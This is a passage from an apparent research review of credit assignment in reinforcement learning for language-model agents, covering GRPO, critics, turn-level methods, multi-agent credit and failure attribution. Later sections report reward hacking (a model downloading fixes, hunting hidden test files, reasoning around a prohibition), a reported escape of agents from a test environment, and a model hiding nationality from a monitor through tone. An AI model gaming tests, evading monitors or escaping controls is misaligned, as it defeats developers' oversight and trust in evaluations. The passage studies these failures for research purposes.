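| 500 | +1.7 | −1.4 |

GRPO outperformed the critic-based method, SAO, on single-turn reasoning, but SAO did better when the agent used a tool. Bai and colleagues attribute SAO's slow start to its critic, which at first predicted results less accurately than a constant guess would have. They suggest that the critic later helped with tool use because it could distinguish a good plan from a bad tool call in the same run, whereas a finished text solution has less structure of this kind.

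This fits DeepSeek's experience that GRPO works well for reasoning in text. But the final gaps are small for a set of 90 problems, and the "agent" task was still math, so the results are weak evidence about agents that browse or edit code. Bai and colleagues propose using group comparisons until the critic is accurate enough, then switching to single runs. In their tests, this removed the early disadvantage and raised the final scores.

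### Comparing turns from different runs

Comparing runs within a group can also assign credit to individual turns without a critic. GiGPO, a method from 2025, compares runs of the same task at points where they reached an identical observation. If three runs in ALFWorld reached the same closed fridge and only the one that opened it succeeded, opening the fridge gets positive credit. GiGPO adds this credit to GRPO's score for the whole run and needs no extra runs.

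However, agents in different states can have identical observations. Suppose two agents see the same locked door, but only the first has the key. If GiGPO groups them, it credits the first for trying the door and penalizes the second, although both took the same action. The comparison is also noisy when only a few runs share an observation.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore varies how much each turn relies on the comparison. Its method, GACA, computes the advantage of turn *t* as

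$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{\text{run}} + \lambda_t A^{\text{turn}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

Here λ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight of the turn-level comparison, not the λ used with critics. *c<sub>t</sub>* measures how surprising the response was to the model that wrote it, relative to the average response in the run. An average response has *c<sub>t</sub>* = 1 and gets three-quarters of its credit from the comparison between turns. A response at least twice as surprising gets all its credit from that comparison. The idea is that when a response is surprising, the agent could easily have done something else, so it is more useful to know how the alternatives turned out.

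The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, with the same training setup for every version:

| Source of credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole run only | 85.9% |
| Comparison between turns only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA with its weights shuffled within each run | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Mixing the two sources clearly helps, but the evidence for varying the mixture is weaker. GACA's lead over the best fixed mixture is about five tasks out of 128, each result comes from a single trained model, and the researchers picked the training checkpoint that scored highest. Still, the low score for shuffled weights suggests that it matters which turns get the larger weights. The extra computation takes only 0.09 seconds in a training step of about six minutes.

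### Letting the model judge its own actions

Hindsight credit assignment needs the probability of each action given the outcome, which usually comes from a separately trained network. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model to estimate it. After a successful run, their method, HCAPO, adds the final state to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This takes about 8% of the training time because the model only rescores existing text.

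HCAPO turns these scores into credit by dividing each one by the average for the run:

$$\rho_t = \frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k}$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the typical probability per token of action *t*, given the successful ending. The method multiplies the run's return by ρ<sub>*t*</sub>, within limits. It then compares the result across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

With 7-billion-parameter models, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and on 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1%. The agent also learned to finish WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. But GiGPO had already reached 90.8% on ALFWorld. Tan and colleagues list GiGPO at 72.8% on WebShop, while the GACA paper cites 75.2%, which would put GiGPO ahead of HCAPO.

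The formula also differs from the original theory, which divides by the same action's probability before the outcome was known. Suppose a run has four routine actions that the model would choose 99% of the time whether or not it knows the outcome, and one crucial action whose probability rises from 20% to 60% once the model knows the outcome. In the original theory, the routine actions have a ratio of 1, meaning no special credit, and the crucial one has a ratio of 3. HCAPO's ratios are about 1.09 for the routine actions and 0.66 for the crucial one, so it wrongly favors the routine actions. Its good results may therefore come partly from discouraging actions that look pointless in hindsight, which would also explain the shorter runs.

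### Testing one part of a run

Sampling continuations before and after every step, as VinePPO does for math, would take a lot of computation for an agent because each sample requires restoring the environment. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which uses a language model to choose where to sample. The model compares a successful run with failed runs of the same task and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference between success and failure.

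ProVer bases any extra credit for the segment on new attempts by the agent, not on the judge's opinion. The program restores the environment to its state just before the segment and just after it, and the agent makes eight attempts from each point. As in VinePPO, the difference between the two success rates is the estimated advantage. ProVer adds this estimate to the GRPO advantage of every token in the segment only if it is positive.

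Jung and colleagues trained models of 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. The table gives the average success rate over all three:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as ProVer uses | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Scores taken directly from a judge (CriticSearch) | 54.3% | 62.3% |
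| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra runs alone did not help, so the improvement came from how ProVer used them. Having a judge choose the segments also helped. On the search questions, 63% of the segments the judge chose had a positive estimate, compared with only about 20% of randomly chosen ones. The larger model's success rate was 47.0% with the judge and 42.8% with random segments. A small judge was enough, and the most capable one tested did not give the best result on any task. ProVer made the agent write only 2% to 17% more text during training.

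Eight attempts from each point give only a rough estimate. If a segment has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time, the estimate is positive by chance in about 40% of cases. Since ProVer ignores negative estimates, these errors don't cancel out, and such a segment receives an average bonus of about 0.1. ProVer also needs an environment that the program can restore, which rules out most live websites.

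### Longer tasks

The published tests of HCAPO, GACA and ProVer all use models with at most 7 billion parameters, on tasks such as ALFWorld and WebShop that take no more than a few dozen steps. The best ALFWorld scores are now above 95%, which leaves little room to tell methods apart. Zhang notes that researchers have mostly evaluated credit assignment on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while coding agents often take 50 to 100 or more. Methods that rely on repeated observations may do worse in large codebases, where two runs rarely reach exactly the same state.

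*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is one exception. It trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on long search tasks. When an agent's history becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the most important earlier turns, and the method uses these citations as a first guess at which turns deserve credit.

To keep the agent from citing every turn, the program compares similar turns across runs. A turn gets extra credit if the agent cites it in at least two successful runs and no failed ones. It gets no bonus if the agent cites it in both successful and failed runs. It can get a larger penalty if the agent cites it in at least two failed runs and no successful ones.

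This method beat the strongest other training method on BrowseComp-Plus, a test in which agents answer hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. It led by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with the larger one, or about seven and five questions on a test of only 83. It also led by almost five points on each of two other research benchmarks.

Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, the assumption Minsky warned about. In some runs of the key-and-door task, the agent would take the key and then walk past the door. If it cited the key in those runs, taking the key would lose its bonus, because the agent would cite the key in both successful and failed runs.

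### Crediting actions taken together

An agent can also take several actions at once and receive one result for all of them. *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the advertising system of the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. A language model rewrites a user's search in five ways, the system collects advertisements for each version, and the advertisements all compete for the same limited space. A rewrite that works well alone may add nothing if another finds the same advertisements.

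Suppose there is room for one advertisement, and rewrite A finds one worth 10 while rewrite B finds one worth 9. Together they are still worth only 10, and the usual ways of dividing the credit disagree:

| Rule | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each rewrite alone | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Loss if the rewrite is left out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

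CASI uses the Shapley value to assign credit among five rewrites. It saves the advertisements that each rewrite found and combines them in all 31 groups, and a fixed scoring program estimates the value of each group. CASI then raises the credit of rewrites that contributed more than average and lowers the others by the same total amount. Scoring all 31 groups is manageable because CASI doesn't have to repeat the searches. With 20 rewrites there would be over a million groups, so CASI would have to score a sample of them.

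After training, Cheng and colleagues measured the value of the chosen advertisements by replaying the auction on 1,000 new requests:

| Training method | Average value over five training runs |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 60.3 |
| Same credit for all five rewrites | 43.3 |
| Credit for each rewrite's value alone | 55.0 |
| Shapley credit (CASI) | 66.7 |

CASI was the only method that improved on the starting model. The scoring program agreed with the replayed auctions only 59% of the time on whether adding a rewrite helped or hurt, so the other methods may have learned to raise their scores while lowering real value. With a different scorer, the Shapley credits matched the credits from the replayed auctions no more closely than the simpler credits did. In a week-long test on 10% of live traffic, the new system raised the main measure of value to advertisers by 3.5%. That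 test compared it with the existing system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Shapley credit.

### Credit among several agents

When several agents work toward the same goal, training also has to divide credit among them. If every agent receives the team's reward, an agent that did its job badly gets rewarded whenever the others succeed. In 2001 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described a remedy called difference rewards, which applies the leave-one-out difference to agents instead of actions:

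$$D_i = R(a) - R(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here *R*(*a*) is the team's reward for everyone's actions, and the second term is the reward the team would get if agent *i* took a default action, *c<sub>i</sub>*, instead. That term doesn't depend on what agent *i* chose, so any choice that raises the agent's own reward also raises the team's.

COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the default action with the agent's average behavior. A shared critic that sees every agent's action estimates the team's return *Q*, and each agent's advantage is

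$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

This version assumes that each agent sees the whole state. Suppose one agent decides whether to take the key and another decides at the same time whether to try the door, each with probability 0.5. The table gives the credit for the key agent first and the door agent second:

| What the agents do | Team reward minus average | Difference reward | COMA |
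|---|---|---|---|
| Key taken, door tried | +0.75, +0.75 | 1, 1 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Key taken, door not tried | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.5 |
| Key left, door tried | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.5, 0 |
| Key left, door not tried | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When agents are trained on a shared team reward, an agent that took the key is penalized even if the team failed because its partner ignored the door. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) penalizes only the agent whose choice made the difference, in this case the partner.

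COMA has to average over every action an agent could have taken, which is easy for a robot with ten possible moves but impossible for a language model that could write any message. Zhang counts only four main methods for dividing credit among language-model agents, three of them from 2026.

SHARP, from February 2026, estimates each agent's Shapley-style contribution from a sample of possible teams, and combines it with the team's reward and a score for tool use. Zhang cites average improvements of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods. MAPPA, from January, has an AI evaluator score every action, so agents get feedback before the team's final result, but the accuracy of the credit depends on the evaluator.

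Dr. MAS deals with a problem that arises when GRPO compares all agents with the same average. Suppose a search agent usually scores 0.8 and a coding agent 0.2. The shared average is 0.5, so a score of 0.3 counts against the coding agent even though it did better than usual. Dr. MAS compares each agent with its own record. According to Zhang, this kept training stable where ordinary GRPO failed and raised scores on math problems by 5.6%.

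The results come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which approach is best. Removing one agent at a time also requires a separate test for each agent, so larger teams need more tests. Zhang notes that if one agent tells another where to find the key, current methods credit the agent that fetches it but not the message that made this possible.

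## What happens when the wrong step is credited or blamed?

Training averages credit over thousands of runs, so some mistakes in assigning it cancel out. An engineer repairing an agent often has only one failed run to study, and if they blame the wrong step, they will fix the wrong thing. Failure attribution is the task of finding the step that caused a failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it.

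### Can people and models find the decisive step?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs in a benchmark called Who&When. Each log records a team of language-model agents failing to answer a real-world question, often after browsing the web. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams, each for a single question. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand.

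The benchmark defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest one counts. Three experts divided up the logs and named one agent, one step and a reason for each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so they discussed these until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The labeling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

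The final labels don't show how much reasonable people differ, because the experts had to agree in the end. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 similar runs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which step caused the failure. They often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

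Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of finding the error with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The table averages tests in which the model knew the correct answer to the question and tests in which it did not:

| Method | Right agent, algorithm-designed teams | Right step, algorithm-designed teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
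|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Averaged over the two groups, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2%. Reading the whole log worked best for the agent, but in the shorter logs, which have at most 10 steps, it identified the step less often than guessing would. Magentic-One's logs have up to 130 steps, and on the longest ones all three methods almost never found the exact step. But when its verdicts were combined over all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, which is often enough to tell a developer where to start.

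Newer models and methods do better, but they still miss many errors. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model that screened the logs directly found the exact step in 29% of the algorithm-designed group and 19% of the Magentic-One group. The paper's own method, which models how errors spread from step to step, had the highest step accuracy of the methods compared. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.516 out of 1 for GPT-5.5 and 0.373 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the algorithm-designed group.

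These scores need a suitable baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that the position of the labeled step can distort them. If errors tend to occur at the same point in a run, a program can score well by always naming that point, without reading the log.

In and colleagues argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are because it accepts only one answer. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers matched the views of different experts well. This test is also easier, since a model gets several guesses and more than one answer counts as right.

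A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses deliberately inserted errors instead of opinions about what went wrong. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

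Real logs can be much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Raj and colleagues note that investigators analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what happened, and that on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before.

Raj and colleagues tested a similar approach on 50 failed runs with a median log of 286,000 tokens, where the model had to classify the first error that mattered. Asking Opus 4.8 only to reconsider raised its score from 0.471 to 0.479. Repeatedly telling it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read raised the score to 0.608. On the short Who&When logs, the same instruction lowered the scores of both models, probably because they had already read everything and the extra prompting only led them to change their answers.

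### Which step counts as the cause?

Part of the disagreement is about what to look for. Suppose the door in the key-and-door task needs a steel key, and a spare steel key lies partway along the corridor. In one run, the agent walks to the wrong shelf, corrects itself, and then takes a copper key by mistake. It walks past the spare and cannot open the door. Before the first step, its chance of success was 80%. The other figures are also invented:

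| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks to the wrong shelf | 70% | −10 |
| 2 | Goes to the right shelf | 80% | +10 |
| 3 | Takes the copper key | 50% | −30 |
| 60 | Walks past the spare steel key | 0% | −50 |

Step 1 is the earliest error, but the agent corrected it itself, so fixing it would not have changed the outcome. Step 3 is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Step 60 was the agent's last chance to recover. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) assigns blame to the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, which here is step 3.

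A method based on advantages could blame step 60 instead. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) picks the step with the lowest estimated reward, which would be the step with the largest drop in the chance of success if those rewards were exact advantages. Which step that is depends on the agent's habits. If this agent almost never noticed spare keys, its chance of success after step 3 might be only 5%, and the largest drop would come at step 3.

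Which step gets blamed also depends on how the run is replayed. Who&When corrects one step and then adjusts the later actions so they are correct too. Taken literally, this definition makes step 1 decisive, because the corrected run would no longer include the copper key. *HPFA* (2026) instead has the model redo every later step. In this example, a new run from step 1 would succeed about 80% of the time because the agent gets another chance to pick the right key. A single successful replay therefore doesn't show that step 1 was to blame. A repair test can also miss a real error in cases of pre-emption, where a backup cause would have produced the same failure.

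Some labels in the Who&When benchmark mark the wrong step as the cause of the final result. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a run where the marked step is step 3, in which a browsing agent failed to open some documents. The agents recovered from that failure, so it can't explain the final result.

### Cheating that passes the test

A developer who trains an agent on such verdicts will often penalize a harmless step. If the judge consistently blames the step where an error becomes visible, the agent learns to avoid that step and keeps making the original error.

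Crediting the wrong step can also preserve useless behavior. John Holland's classifier systems, which he began developing in the 1970s, consisted of many small rules. Each rule passed part of its reward back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules became parasites that activated useful rules and collected a share of the reward without contributing anything.

A different problem is that an outcome reward reinforces whatever came before a success, including cheating. Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs honestly in 98% of its runs and passes the tests in 20% of those. In the other 2%, it downloads the published fix and always passes. Its average success rate is 21.6%, so downloading has an advantage of about +0.78 and working honestly about −0.02. Training will therefore make downloads more common. More accurate credit assignment makes this worse, because it correctly identifies the download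 as the step that led to the reward.

This happened during the training of GLM-5.2, the model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) that learned from single runs with a critic. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model downloaded solution code from the code-sharing site GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and sometimes chained commands to find secret test cases and feed them into its solution. It tried such tricks more often than its predecessor.

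Z.ai added a two-stage filter. Fixed rules flag suspicious commands, and a language model then checks whether each one is an attempt to cheat. If so, the system blocks the command and returns a dummy response, but lets the run continue, because aborting runs had made training less stable. This removes the benefit of cheating without directly penalizing the attempt. With an accurate critic, a blocked download should get about zero credit, since it no longer affects the chance of success.

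*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that examines every solution that passes the tests and gives a reward of zero to those that cheated. This discourages cheating, but when the whole run gets a single score, it also penalizes any honest work in that run.

Developers also try to remove opportunities to copy a solution. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents found fixes in a project's saved history or copied working code from leftover build files, so the developers deleted the history and those files. Removing every such opportunity is hard. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that installed a newer release of the program it was supposed to repair and read the fix there.

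GLM-5.2 still cheated after its release. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gave models 89 tasks in which they could access the solutions and tests, and varied the prompt. GLM-5.2 cheated in 3% to 45% of its runs, depending on the prompt. When instructed not to read the contents of the folder with the answers, it still cheated in 4 of 88 runs. In one of these, it reasoned that the rule prohibited reading the solution script but not running it. GPT-5.6 Sol never cheated under the same instruction, but it cheated in 34% of runs under the most permissive prompt.

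For the next version, GLM-5.3, Z.ai also checked the graders, the programs that scored the agent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a grader's verdict counted only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. However, a grader can pass both checks and still accept a copied solution.

Cheating can also spread beyond the situation where training rewarded it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had learned to exploit its reward under one prompt also did so under others. Its rate of cheating reached 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. Adding a penalty to training reduced cheating to almost zero under all four prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

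### The echo trap

Agents can also get stuck without cheating. *RAGEN* (2025) describes an "echo trap" in which agents start to repeat themselves. As they do, the rewards of different runs become much more alike, and then the training updates suddenly grow.

Credit can contribute to this. Suppose an agent has a safe approach that succeeds 30% of the time and a more ambitious one that succeeds 10% of the time but would reach 90% with practice. If it uses each approach in half of its runs, its average success rate is 20%, and training correctly favors the safe one. Once the agent uses the ambitious approach in only 1% of runs, 85% of groups of 16 runs don't include it, so the agent gets almost no practice at it. The credit was accurate for the agent's current abilities, but following it kept the agent from improving.

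Whole-run credit also reinforces the exact wording of every successful run, so the agent's reasoning becomes more uniform. GRPO can then give a lucky success extra weight. Each success gets an advantage of +1 if 8 of 16 runs succeed, but a single success in 16 gets +3.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smaller in that case. Every phrase in that run gets the same boost. *RAGEN* reduced the problem by selecting which runs to train on, adding a critic and stabilizing the updates.

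### Which consequences an agent learns to pursue

An agent that learns by acting observes only what followed the action it took, not what the alternatives would have led to. Unlike a program that learns to predict, it can't correct itself by comparing each attempt with the right answer. It therefore needs some assumption about which actions to credit for a reward, and that assumption determines which consequences it learns to pursue.

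Most training methods assume that each run is self-contained, so credit stops when the run ends. Suppose an agent could make its next run easier by leaving a door unlocked at the end of this one. Training never rewards this, but if credit carried over, the agent would learn to prepare for later runs. Discounting reduces credit gradually instead of cutting it off, but it also gives the agent little reason to work toward distant rewards.

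A policy-gradient method could credit all earlier actions for each new reward, without dividing experience into runs. Its updates would be very noisy, but it would not require assuming that any reward was unrelated to what came before. This casts doubt on a stronger version of the argument above, which holds that every practical way of assigning credit leaves out some consequences, so training can never produce an agent that pursues all of them.

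### Limiting how far back reward travels

If the reach of credit determines what an agent pursues, a designer can shorten that reach on purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a way to prevent exploits that require at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. Ordinary training passes the final reward back to the first step, even if no human understands why that step helped.

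MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The action gets no credit for later rewards themselves. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its results, because using them would let later rewards affect the action's credit.

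Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It received a reward for valid tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests and code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

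In the second setting, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh applicant whose expenses nearly equaled her income described a low debt-to-income ratio. Its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality made this model's decisions much less accurate. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its accuracy was close to the best possible without that information.

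In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. However, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed. Even when the approval was very noisy, there was an intermediate distance at which the agent finished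 the task without blocking the camera.

MONA stops working if the approval depends on real results. In the loan task, when the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether that decision was correct, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. VinePPO and ProVer also score a step by continuing from it and measuring the outcome. This makes their credit more accurate, but it would also credit the first step of an exploit.

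MONA gives up some performance by design. In a game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go this would be only a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Giving up such moves makes more sense when the reward is unreliable and a surprising plan is as likely to exploit a flaw in the reward as to be a real discovery. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, since developers can still detect and fix most cheating.

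MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The agent can still gain by making its actions look good to the overseer, much as models learn to game process scores. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and a very capable agent might do serious harm in a single step.

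Another objection, which Farquhar and colleagues credit to Richard Ngo, is that a model may learn to pursue its own goals within its internal computation. Removing the reward for long-term exploits might not stop such a model from attempting them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning.

The experiments with language models had only two steps per run. For a coding agent that takes 300 turns, an overseer would have to judge how useful each turn is likely to be without seeing how the run ended. Current models struggle to identify the decisive step even when they can read the whole log.
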